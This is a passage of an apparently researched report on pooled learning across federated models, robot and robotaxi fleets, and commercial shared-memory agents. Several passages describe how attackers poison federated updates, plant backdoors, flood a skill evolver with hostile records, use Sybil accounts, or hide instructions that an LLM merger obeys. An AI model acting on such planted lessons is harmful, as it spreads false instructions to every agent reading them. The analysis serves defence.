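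More recent work gives two reasons to worry less about backdoors, though neither applies to an attacker who can take part in many rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) points out that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest devices keep training the model. It also considers the strongest form of the attack less realistic, because the attacker has to replace the model when training is almost finished.

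Researchers have also begun to defend the shared training of language models. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to compare participants' updates in groups instead of pairs, and to give less weight to those that don't fit with the others or with earlier versions of the model. They tested it with Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 on sorting news stories and questions by topic. Accuracy was 1.21 percent higher than with existing defences, and uncertainty in the model's classifications, measured as entropy, fell by 44 percent. The small gain in accuracy suggests that older defences already worked fairly well on these tasks. Sorting text by topic is also much simpler than an agent's work, and an attacker who aims at one rare action might barely change the scores.

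### When the outlier is honest

All of these rules treat unusual updates as suspicious, but an honest contributor may send an unusual update because its data are unusual. Suppose 100 contributors each report a value for one weight, and up to 20 of them may be attackers. Eighty send 0 and 20 send 1. If the 20 who sent 1 are the attackers, the honest average is 0. But those 20 may be honest contributors from a subsidiary with different data, and the attackers may be 20 of those who sent 0. The honest average is then 20/80, or 0.25. The server receives the same 100 numbers in both cases, so no rule can give the right answer in both.

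Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, express this limit as a ratio. They divide the squared error of a rule's result by the variance among honest contributors, and take the worst case. For any rule, the ratio is at least

f / (n − 2f).

With 20 attackers among 100, the ratio is 20/60, or one third, as in the example. With 40 attackers, it is 2. If honest contributors all agree, their variance is zero and a good rule makes no error. The more they differ, the more damage the same number of attackers can do.

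The paper also gives the first proof that *MultiKrum* is robust. This rule averages the updates with the lowest Krum scores, and engineers already preferred it to Krum. With 20 attackers among 100 and 80 updates averaged, the paper's formulas put MultiKrum's worst-case ratio between 1.3 and 4.4, compared with 1.6 to 7.8 for Krum.

Differences between honest devices' data can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided a set of photographs unevenly among 1,000 devices and compared the rules. The plain average and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6 percent accuracy, MultiKrum 86.2, the median 84.2 and Bulyan 81.1. Krum reached only 46.9 percent, because it builds each new model from one device's update and no single device had photographs that represented everyone's. A fleet whose users do very different work could therefore lose more accuracy by using Krum than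 it would from a realistic attack.

### Averaging what agents learn

Some agents do share model weights. In *Fed-SE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of the language model Llama-2-Chat-7B, each in its own environment: a grid world, a web shop, a crafting game, a maze and the word game Wordle. In each of 20 rounds, every copy attempted tasks, saved its successful trajectories and trained an *adapter* on them. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. A server then took the unweighted mean of the five adapters, and every copy started the next round from that mean.

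The agents succeeded in 66 percent of tasks. Copies that shared adapters but learned only from a fixed set of demonstrations succeeded in 56 percent, and copies that learned from demonstrations without sharing succeeded in 53 percent. The first two groups both shared adapters, so the ten-point gap between them reflects learning from new attempts. Among copies that learned only from demonstrations, sharing added three points, or about six if all five environments count equally. *Fed-SE* doesn't include agents that learned from their own new attempts without sharing, so its results don't measure what sharing added to that kind of learning.

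The web shop also showed some negative transfer. Copies that learned alone from demonstrations succeeded 68 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for those that shared adapters and 66 percent for Fed-SE.

Average success fell from 66.1 to 59.8 percent when the server weighted adapters by their number of successful trajectories instead of equally, because the grid world produces many easy successes and its adapter dominated the rest. Success fell much further, to 40.5 percent, when the agents also trained on their failures, and on Wordle it fell to zero after the eighth round. So even without an attacker, one participant with a faulty success filter could do a lot of damage.

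Fed-SE has no defence against bad contributors, and the proof about averages applies to it because it averages adapters. A participant with access to the other four adapters could set the shared adapter to any value. The server could use a median or Krum instead, because adapters are lists of numbers, but five contributors in five different environments are close to the worst case for such rules. Krum would pick one environment's adapter and discard what the other four had learned. Bulyan needs at least seven participants, so it couldn't run with five.

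A smaller complication is that an adapter consists of pairs of matrices that the model multiplies together, and Fed-SE averages the matrices before multiplying. If one copy's pair is 1 and 1 and another's is 3 and 3, the products are 1 and 9, which average 5. Averaging first gives 2 times 2, or 4. A rule that protects the average of the matrices therefore doesn't protect exactly the change to the model.

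### From numbers to words

Most fleets of agents share lessons in words, and the theorems don't easily apply to lessons in that form. The average of ports 8080 and 8443 is 8261.5, which isn't a port. Sentences also have no natural distance between them. "Use port 8443" and "use port 8448" differ by one character, but only one of them works, while two lessons with no words in common can mean the same thing. Software can convert sentences into lists of numbers and measure the distance between those, but that distance mostly reflects similarity of topic. "Delete the temporary files when finished" and "delete the source files when finished" would be close together despite their different meanings.

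A language model therefore has to do the merging, as in FedSkillGit. Yang and colleagues observe that this makes the server an agent. Unlike a median, an agent can misunderstand an update or obey an instruction hidden in it. A bad sentence in a tool's description is also an instruction to every agent that reads it, whereas a bad update to a model's weights changes them only slightly.

The two kinds of merging also respond differently to a growing fleet. Under the limit Yin and colleagues derived, the damage depends on the share of bad contributors, so three among 100 do less harm than three among 30. In the attack on SkillClaw, the number of hostile records mattered more than their share, because the evolver looked for recurring patterns without counting the contributors who hadn't reported them.

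Honest lessons can also be lost when most instances have nothing to report. Brito and Baquero (2026) note in *When Latent Agents Lie* that an honest agent can be an outlier because it saw something the others did not. In a fleet of 1,000 that meets a rare failure twice a day, two instances may report the remedy while the other 998 report nothing, so a rule that follows the majority would never adopt it.

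The evolver could count supporters instead of measuring distance, but this takes time. If up to f contributors may be working together, the evolver needs more than f supporters before it accepts a lesson. The gate that requires three independent users therefore protects against two attackers. To withstand ten attackers, or 1 percent of the fleet, the evolver would need 11 supporters, which takes five or six days at two failures a day. If each of 20 departments needs its own remedy and sees its failure once every ten days, collecting 11 reports takes almost four months.

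The count is also useful only if the supporters are separate people. Sybil identities, which are extra accounts run by one attacker, defeat the numerical rules too, because every theorem behind those rules takes the number of attackers as given. If the attacker in the five-device example opens four more accounts and sends 100 from each, five of the nine updates are 100, so the median is 100. Secure aggregation makes such accounts harder to detect because it hides which account sent which update.

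Some parts of a textual pool are numerical, and robust rules such as the median work on them. Suppose five participants test a lesson on their own tasks and report how much it raised their success rates. Four report gains of 4, 5, 6 and 8 points, and a dishonest fifth reports 90. The mean is 22.6 points, but the median is a plausible 6. But if the lesson helps only one participant, such as a subsidiary, the reports might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 30 points. The median is then 0, and the server rejects a lesson that the subsidiary badly needs.

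Participants can avoid this by deciding for themselves, as in the acceptance test that Yang and colleagues propose. The test's guarantee depends only on the participant's own results, so it holds even if every other contributor is malicious. No averaging rule offers as strong a guarantee, but the test needs a great many tasks.

Written lessons have one clear advantage over model weights when honest contributors disagree. A server that averages weights has to settle on one value for each, but a written lesson can include the conditions under which it applies, such as port 8443 at head office and 8080 at the subsidiary. Yang and colleagues describe a system called FedWorld that labels each rule about how an environment behaves as shared, specific to one group, private or unresolved. These labels matter because, in work they cite, agents trained together could cope with differences in their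 tasks but not with differences in how their environments behaved, and a service that listens on a different port is a difference in the environment.

Labels of this sort let the subsidiary's lesson survive without majority support, but an attacker can use them too. If an attacker labels a false rule as applying only to one small office, hardly anyone outside it will have the experience to dispute the rule.

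## Observation: robots and vehicles that learn as a fleet

Robots pooled experience years before language-model agents did. RoboEarth, a European research project that began around 2010, gave robots an online database of maps, objects and task instructions, so that one robot could download what another had worked out. Around the same time, James Kuffner, then at Google, coined the term *cloud robotics* for moving a robot's memory and computing to remote servers. RoboEarth's entries were explicit descriptions, similar to the lessons that language-model agents write today. Many later projects instead pooled raw data from robots' attempts and used it to train one neural network for all the robots.

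Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) ran 6 to 14 robot arms at a time for two months and recorded more than 800,000 attempts to pick up objects (*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*). A single arm working at the same pace would have needed 12 to 28 months to make as many attempts. They used the attempts to train a network to predict from camera images whether a movement would end in a successful grasp. The network also worked on objects the arms had never handled.

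In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016) found that four robots learning together to open doors trained faster than a single robot. Their shared *policy*, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements, also worked better in new conditions.

### Ninety-six robots on one policy

Robots can now keep learning from the work they do. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, such as restocking groceries, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. The robots sent their successes, failures and any human interventions to a central learner, which updated the policy and sent it back. The average success rate reached 95 percent, and the process typically took only a few hours of real-world practice.

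*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests how the gain depends on the number of robots. People first taught the robots by demonstrating each task and correcting mistakes. The robots then worked on their own, while operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of that robot's record from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched every robot's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the policy more heavily on what the robots had done at those moments. Kim and colleagues matched situations similarly for language-model agents, but those agents read the retrieved record during the task, whereas the robots' software used the records to update the policy's weights.

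Across five tasks, average success rose from 36.3 percent after the demonstrations to 81.0 percent after the corrections, and to 97.3 percent after the robots had learned from one another's attempts. People's corrections produced most of the improvement, and the fleet's own experience removed most of the remaining failures.

The longest task was packing a phone and its accessories into a box. The policy failed in 25 of 120 trials at the start, in 16 after training with 16 robots, and in 2 after training with 96. After training with only eight robots, the policy was worse than at the start, both on this task and on assembling a stool. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not record enough successes to match the many ways of failing.

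Each robot worked for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much experience as 16. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more data. The difference hardly matters to a company that wants a better policy by next week, because a larger fleet lets it collect more data in that time. The conditions also favoured pooling, since all the robots were the same model and those on the same task faced the same kind of scene.

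In the 96-robot run, an equipment or network fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and the fleet lost only 1.3 percent of total robot time to faults. A fault in the shared policy, however, would affect every robot that loaded it.

### How one car's experience reaches the others

Makers of self-driving cars run a similar loop with more steps between experience and release. At an event for investors in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained how the company's cars learn to predict that another driver is about to cut in. The cars upload clips of vehicles moving into their lane. Software can label the moments before each move automatically because the rest of the clip shows what the other vehicle did. Engineers retrain the network on these clips and send it to customers' cars, where it first runs in what Tesla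 calls *shadow mode*, making predictions without affecting the driving. The cars upload cases in which the predictions were wrong, and engineers train the network on those too. They let it affect the driving only once they consider it accurate enough.

Other lessons take more human work. Tesla's software sometimes mistook a bicycle on the back of a car for a separate road user. Engineers collected similar images from the fleet, and people labelled each car and its bicycle as a single object.

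Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, automates part of the search for weaknesses. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that trains and tests it, and a Critic that evaluates the Driver's performance. According to Waymo (2026), the Critic detects undesirable driving on the road and in simulation. When the simulated car brakes or swerves, the traffic around it reacts, so engineers can test rare events before a real car encounters them. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that internal committees help judge whether the remaining risk is within preset targets.

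These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't easily check how well each step works. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher, objects in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that it is unclear what ties the results to reality when one AI system tests another.

### What the crash figures can show

Waymo's own analysis through June 2026 covers about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. They were in 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed, but also that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. An earlier version of Waymo's analysis used human crash rates for surface streets,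 which are a poor guide to safety on freeways.

The figures also compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with self-driving cars that learn separately. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many other ways, such as having sensors on all sides and never driving drunk, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from pooling.

A low average crash rate also doesn't rule out faults that affect every car, and serious crashes are too rare to reveal such a fault quickly. Waymo (2026) had counted 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At one serious crash per 90 million miles, one happens about every five months. If a new release made them ten times as common, the fleet would still have only about one every two weeks. Engineers have to look for less serious signs, such as near misses and traffic citations.

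### A fault in 3,067 cars

Waymo found one fault this way in the autumn of 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, but some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

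The cars already had a feature that made them avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing. The old feature caused this only in combination with the new predictions. In the Trace2Skill experiments, the effect of an edit to a written skill likewise depended on what else the skill contained.

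The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such cases found the cause. A committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last car got the fix 56 days after the first known case. Waymo knew of no collisions but had received 12 citations.

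Twelve citations among 3,067 cars is about one for every 250. Shared software had spread the fault, but the owner of a single car would probably never have noticed a pattern. A company that sees every car's records can, and pooling those records helped to expose the fault.

The fix may not have been enough. Austin's school district complained that the updates weren't working as intended (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo declared it complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

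At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly in January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

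### Six recalls and a freeway ban

A recall is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and can change their software remotely, so nobody has to bring a car in. The table lists the school-bus recall and five others from 2025 and 2026.

| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Had released newer software in November 2024 |
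| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Fixed in every car 56 days after the first known case |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | 3,791 | Restricted driving the same day; final fix not ready at filing |
| July 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Updated every car 79 days after the first listed event |
| November 2026 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Stopped freeway driving; final fix not ready |
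| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Completed the update on 6 November |

Collisions that injured nobody revealed the first of these faults, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) notes that the latest two recalls appear to cover Waymo's entire fleet. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

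The freeway incidents came in clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five cars that drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Human drivers also misread cones, but each judges separately, while these seven cars all relied on the same software. The other six did not learn from the first car's mistake that day.

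By 29 June, every car had software that was better at recognising construction zones, but Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets. Passengers in Phoenix lost the service because of a decision about California, but the software in their cars had the same weakness.

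### Quick restrictions and slow lessons

A fleet of cars can react within a day if it doesn't need to learn anything new. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possible floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove on. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep all its driverless cars away from fast roads that might be flooded. These restrictions resemble written lessons because people can read and edit them. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall on 6 May.

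Restrictions also limit what the fleet can learn. Driverless cars that stay off freeways gather no new evidence about them, just as Zollman's researchers stop gathering evidence about the better treatment once they give up on it. Until the cars return to freeways, Waymo has to study lane closures through simulation, past records or supervised driving.

New driving software reaches the fleet much more slowly than a shared note reaches other agents. The August 2025 release took about four weeks to reach most of Waymo's cars. Even the urgent school-bus fix took 6 days from approval to the first car and 18 days to the last. A slower release gives engineers more time to find faults, but the August release still contained one.

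People also decide which of the cars' experiences become training data. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant a lesson than in SkillClaw, where the evolver reads every user's sessions. An attacker could still stage misleading scenes on the road, but these would affect training only if engineers selected the recordings without noticing anything odd.

Regulators provide an outside check. Waymo itself decided to recall the cars that passed school buses, but NHTSA had been investigating since October 2025. In an email (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), the agency asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up times, as Austin's schools had requested, and whether it had fixed the software. The recall filings also make the dates, causes and numbers of vehicles public, whereas a company normally files no such report when its office agents share a wrong lesson about invoices.

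Finally, lessons held in a network's weights are hard to find and correct. Waymo's engineers could trace the school-bus fault to a changed prediction and a rule about blocking other vehicles. An *end-to-end* system, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into driving, may have no such separate steps to examine. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo argues that its competitors' growing reliance on these systems creates risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but the difficulty is real. Anyone can correct the number in a note about port 8443, but to remove a fault from a network, engineers have to retrain it and then test whether the fault is gone.

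## Observation: shared memory in commercial agents

Office and programming agents have no equivalent of Waymo's recall filings, so most public evidence about their shared memory comes from the documentation and tests of the companies that sell it. The products also change within months, so this evidence may soon be out of date.

### Facts that cite the code

GitHub opened Copilot Memory to all paying customers as a public preview in January 2026. In March, it turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers but left it off by default for companies, whose administrators can turn it on. Three agents share each repository's memory store: one writes code, one reviews it, and one works from the command line.

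GitHub gives the example of a version number that appears in an app's code, on its server and in its documentation. While reviewing a change, the review agent notices that the developer updated all three together. It saves the fact that the three must match, with the file and line number of each. When the coding agent later changes one of them, it uses this fact to update the other two. If a new developer changes only one, the review agent can point out the missing updates.

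GitHub considered a central service that would merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and remove stale facts, much as an evolver does. It decided that this would be complicated and expensive at its scale, and that agents would still have to check each fact against the version of the code they were working on. Agents therefore check a fact when they use it, by opening the cited lines. If the code contradicts the fact or the lines don't exist, their instructions encourage them to save a corrected version. By November 2026, according to the documentation of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, agents could also upvote a fact they had verified and downvote an outdated one.

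This design gives every reader a chance to correct an entry for the readers after it. Suppose agents read a wrong entry one after another, and each catches the mistake with probability c. On average,

(1 − c)/c

agents follow the entry before one corrects it. If each catches the mistake 90 percent of the time, the average is about 0.1. At 50 percent it is 1, and at 10 percent it is 9. A bigger fleet doesn't raise the average unless many agents read the entry at the same moment. But the formula assumes that the agents judge independently, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

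Checking a citation also shows only whether a note matches the code. If the operations team moves the invoice service and updates its deployment file, an agent that opens the file will see that the note about port 8443 is wrong. If the team changes the live system but not the file, the note will still appear correct. The advice to clear the cache before connecting could also pass the check even if it were wrong, because nothing in the code contradicts it. GitHub's claim in March that stale or inaccurate context is never used was therefore too strong.

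The three agents' shared store also creates a risk for code review, which is supposed to catch the coding agent's mistakes. If a wrong convention passes the citation check, the coding agent may follow it and the review agent may approve the result because it relies on the same convention.

### What GitHub's own tests show

GitHub tested the citation check by planting false facts in repositories. The facts contradicted the code, and their citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that agents noticed the contradictions and corrected the entries in every case.

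This is good evidence that agents open the citations. But each planted fact had two signs that it was false, and the test didn't include a false fact with a plausible citation. GitHub also doesn't report the number of cases. With a perfect result, the true failure rate could still be as high as almost 10 percent if there were 30 cases, or 1 percent if there were 300.

In a second test, agents filled a memory store while working on old tasks, and GitHub deliberately included many facts from abandoned code. Even with this noisy store, the review agent's precision (the share of its comments that were right) rose by 3 percent, and its recall (the share of problems it found) rose by 4 percent.

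GitHub then ran A/B tests, in which a company gives a feature to some users, withholds it from others and compares the results.

| Agent | Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Proposed changes that developers merged | 83% | 90% |
| Review agent | Comments that received positive feedback | 75% | 77% |

GitHub puts the probability of differences this large arising by chance at less than 1 in 100,000. To reach that level, each group would need at least about 900 proposed changes and 18,000 review comments, assuming each is independent. The benefit is small for the review agent but substantial for the coding agent, whose share of work that developers didn't merge fell from 17 to 10 percent.

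Only GitHub could have run these tests, because nobody else can switch the feature on and off for its customers. A live comparison is also better evidence of cause and effect than a benchmark. But GitHub chose the measures, published the results to promote the product, and hasn't released the data. It doesn't say whether it divided users, repositories or individual tasks between the two groups. Many comments from one user are weaker evidence than the same number from different users, so the true statistical significance could be lower.

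The comparison was between shared memory and no memory, so it can't show how much of the gain came from other people's work. In a repository with one active developer, the "shared" facts all come from that developer's own sessions. ShareMem's experiment on recorded web pages showed that private memory alone can provide most of the improvement.

The merge rate is a net figure as well. A seven-point rise might mean that, in every hundred changes, memory led to seven extra merges and prevented none, or that it led to ten and prevented three. Developers can also merge code that follows a wrong convention if they don't notice the mistake.

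### Which facts survive 28 days

By May 2026, GitHub had revised its documentation to say that the 28-day limit applies only to unused entries, and that the 28 days may restart whenever an agent validates and uses an entry.

The expiry rule removes entries that agents rarely use, whether or not they are true. It suits facts that agents need every week. But a fact that matters only when the company closes its accounts at the end of the month comes up every 28 to 31 days, so it will usually expire just before an agent needs it again, and that agent will have to rediscover it. A popular entry can stay indefinitely, even if it is wrong, as long as its citation keeps passing the check.

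Limiting contributions to people with write access doesn't guarantee that those people wrote the underlying code. GitHub acknowledges that agents can pick up facts from proposed changes that nobody merged, and it relies on the citation check to keep those facts from having any effect.

A repository's administrators can also delete a fact for everyone, but according to VS Code, a user who asks the agent to forget a fact only downvotes it. VS Code also has an experimental option that keeps the facts in a file alongside the code, so a team can review changes and restore old versions as it does with its code. The company's memory policies on GitHub don't apply to this file, so disabling the cloud service doesn't necessarily disable the file option.

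### Memory that belongs to a channel

Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat program Slack, shares more widely. It follows conversations and offers help without being asked, according to The Next Web's article on its June 2026 release to business customers, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*.

Claude Tag organizes its memory by channel rather than by person. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, as of July 2026, memory from public channels is shared across the workspace, while each private channel has its own store. One-to-one messages also stay separate. The memory contains facts that people ask Claude to remember and Claude's own notes.

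If someone in a public channel mentions that the invoice service has moved to port 8443, Claude can use that information to help colleagues elsewhere in the workspace. Anthropic lets anyone in a channel save, read and correct the channel's memory by talking to Claude. This makes a wrong port number easy to fix, but a mistaken colleague can just as easily overwrite a correct one. The attacks on shared workplace channels exploit the same openness.

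Removing what Claude has learned takes more care. If a public channel becomes private, notes Claude already saved for the whole workspace stay there until an Owner, the highest level of administrator, deletes them. An administrator who deletes a set of access permissions removes the passwords and keys in it, but not the memory. As of August 2026, companies on the Enterprise plan could have inactive sessions and their transcripts deleted automatically, but Anthropic specifies that this setting doesn't delete memory.

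A note can therefore outlast the conversation it came from. If a colleague later doubts the note, the transcript that would show who said it and under what conditions it was true may be gone. This is less of a problem for Copilot's entries, because the code they cite is still there to read.

### Tencent's shared assets

The Chinese technology company Tencent released version 2.0 of its open-source agent memory on 3 August 2026, as Open Source For You's *Tencent Cloud Open Sources TencentDB Agent Memory v2.0* reports. The new version added Team Memory, which stores four kinds of material:

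- *Chat Memory* holds preferences, facts and decisions from past conversations.
- *Skills* are procedures distilled from completed work.
- *LLM-Wiki* turns documents into linked pages that agents can search.
- *Code-Graph* maps a program's files and functions, so that an agent can see what a change might affect.

An agent receives only what its role requires. For example, an agent that fixes bugs might get the code map and past troubleshooting skills, while one that analyses customers' requirements gets the wiki and earlier discussions.

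According to *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026), everything in Team Memory starts out private. An owner can share an item with the whole team, selected users or a particular agent. Skills must pass a review before the team can use them. This admission rule is stricter than Copilot's, but it is somewhat slower, since a discovery helps nobody else until its owner shares it.

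Tencent's documentation covers what happens afterwards much less completely. Kerner found no description of how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already read and used, or of how to resolve a conflict between two agents' memories. Software developers raised the same issue within hours of the launch. One of them, Austin Green, asked whose memory takes precedence when two colleagues' agents record contradictory facts about the same part of a program.

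Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) describes a record of each item's owner, version, status and usage, which provides some of what a team would need to correct a wrong fact. With a complete usage record, the team could find every agent that had read the fact and review what it did next. But someone would first have to discover the error, and Tencent hasn't documented a procedure for the steps after that.

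Team Memory also works with agents from different companies, including Tencent's own CodeBuddy, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code. A team can therefore use several models with one store, though all of them would read any wrong entries in it.

### What customers tell Salesforce's agents

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, announced Agent Memory on 3 December 2026. Its chief marketing officer, Desiree Motamedi, explained that Salesforce's agents could already read a company's business data through a product called Data 360, and that Agent Memory adds what comes up in conversations between agents, employees and customers (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*).

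For instance, if a customer tells a sales agent that their company plans to expand into Europe, a marketing agent could use this to plan a campaign. An earlier Salesforce page uses the word "memory" differently, calling Data 360 itself "the memory". Sharing a database gives agents the same records, whereas Agent Memory is meant to pass on what one agent has learned.

It also makes customers a source of shared knowledge. Customers have no obligation to be accurate, and a sales agent may misunderstand them. A second new product, Agent Identity, could limit the consequences. For example, a company can let an agent read a customer's account and draft an email, but require a person to review the email before it is sent. The announcement describes what the two products are for, but it isn't evidence of how well they work.

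### Corrections that look like duplicates

Shared memories often reject new entries that closely resemble existing ones, to avoid repetition. The makers of MemClaw, the commercial service that sets sharing boundaries by rule, found that this filtering can also block corrections.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports a May 2026 test of the live MemClaw service. The test used 200 pairs of contradictory facts, such as two different locations for the same service. MemClaw's mechanism for detecting contradictions and marking the older fact as outdated worked in all 90 pairs for which both facts entered the store. But a duplicate filter runs first, and it rejected 206 of the 400 entries. Some were real duplicates, because the test program used repetitive wording. Others were the kind of correction that is most important to store. "The invoice service listens on 8080" and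 "The invoice service listens on 8443" differ only in the port number, so the filter may reject the second and leave the first in place.

The test also showed that an agent meant to read only its own group's entries could open another group's entry if it knew the identification number. The service had correctly identified the agent but didn't use that identity to restrict access. The makers fixed the fault the next day, and all 36 further attempts failed. Searches also returned entries that the agent wasn't entitled to see in 72 of 164 attempts, although a separate test of 80 searches by agents from other groups found no leaks.

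MemClaw's record of origins did better. Its makers created 50 chains of four entries, with each entry based on the one before, and the service traced every chain back to its first entry with the correct author at each step. An operator who found a mistake in the first entry could therefore find the three later entries that built on it. The makers ran this test themselves, but they published unfavourable results too, along with the software to repeat the test.

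*Governed Memory* (Taheri, 2026) describes a similar service that Personize.ai runs commercially. Taheri works for Personize.ai, although Kerner calls the paper independent of any vendor. The service is designed for companies whose sales, support and marketing agents deal with the same customers but don't share information. At these companies, when the legal department changes a policy, someone has to update each agent separately.

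Taheri tested how the system handles changing facts by having it store an old fact and later a newer one that contradicted it, in each of 30 invented cases. It answered with the newer fact in 25 cases, and in 15 of these it also mentioned the old one as background. It gave only the old fact in one case and neither fact in the other four. The service ranks entries partly by age, and an entry's recency weight halves every 38 days. This helps when facts change often, but a port number stored a year ago keeps only about 0.1 percent of its original recency weight, even if it is still correct.

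In another test, the system wrote sales emails to ten potential customers, three times each. The average score was 79.5 out of 100 without memory, 85.2 with unfiltered memory, and 85.9 with the full system. Unfiltered memory alone produced nearly all of the improvement, though emails are a poor test of features meant to keep records accurate.

The paper contains little about production use. Personize.ai ran its experiments through the same software its customers use, but on invented data. In the main test, the system captured 99.6 percent of the facts in 250 documents. Taheri says it captures a somewhat smaller share in customers' real data, but gives no figure. The paper also doesn't test what happens when several agents write about the same customer at once, which Taheri considers a realistic and still open problem.

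Other designs differ in who may change an entry. According to *Entity-Collision* (2026), the memory system Mem0 switched in April 2026 to only adding facts, while Letta lets a language model manage its own memory. The paper's system, Engram, applies fixed rules and requires several sources to agree before it retires a category of information. This stops a single contributor from removing useful information, but harmful information also takes longer to remove.

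### How the products compare

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) finds that memories built into individual agents tend to be hard to inspect and to lack rules on how long entries last, while large providers offer more administrative controls. The table compares five services on these points.

| | Copilot Memory | Team Memory | Claude Tag | MemClaw | Governed Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
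| Date of the information | January to November 2026 | August 2026 | June to August 2026 | May 2026 | March 2026 |
| Widest sharing | One repository | A team | A workspace | One customer's agents | One organisation |
| Who adds entries | Agents working for people with write access | Team members and their agents | Anyone in the channel, and Claude | Agents with permission | Any connected agent |
| Check on entries | Agents check citations before use | Review of skills before sharing | Claude chooses what to note | Filter for duplicates | Quality scores and a filter for duplicates |
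| Expiry | After 28 days without use | No process documented for facts already in use | Session retention setting doesn't cover memory | Newer fact marks the old one outdated | Older entries lose weight |
| Deletion | Repository administrators | People can prune entries | Workspace Owners | Not tested | Automatic pruning of stale entries |
| Record of origin | Lines of code | Owner, version and usage | Memory files in the admin settings | Author and earlier entries | Source, method and model |

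The entry on deletion in Team Memory comes from a third-party guide, skills.sh's *agent-memory*, not from Tencent.

All five services limit who can read an entry, but their methods for withdrawing one are less developed. *Always-On Agents* likewise finds that designs for shared memory tend to specify access but leave revocation vague. Deleting an entry also doesn't undo what agents did based on it. If an agent copied a wrong port number from an entry into a program, the program still contains that number after an administrator deletes the entry.

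### Wrong entries that nobody reports

GitHub's account of building Copilot Memory doesn't describe a live incident in which one shared entry misled several agents. Neither do the papers on MemClaw and Governed Memory. This is weak evidence that such incidents are rare.

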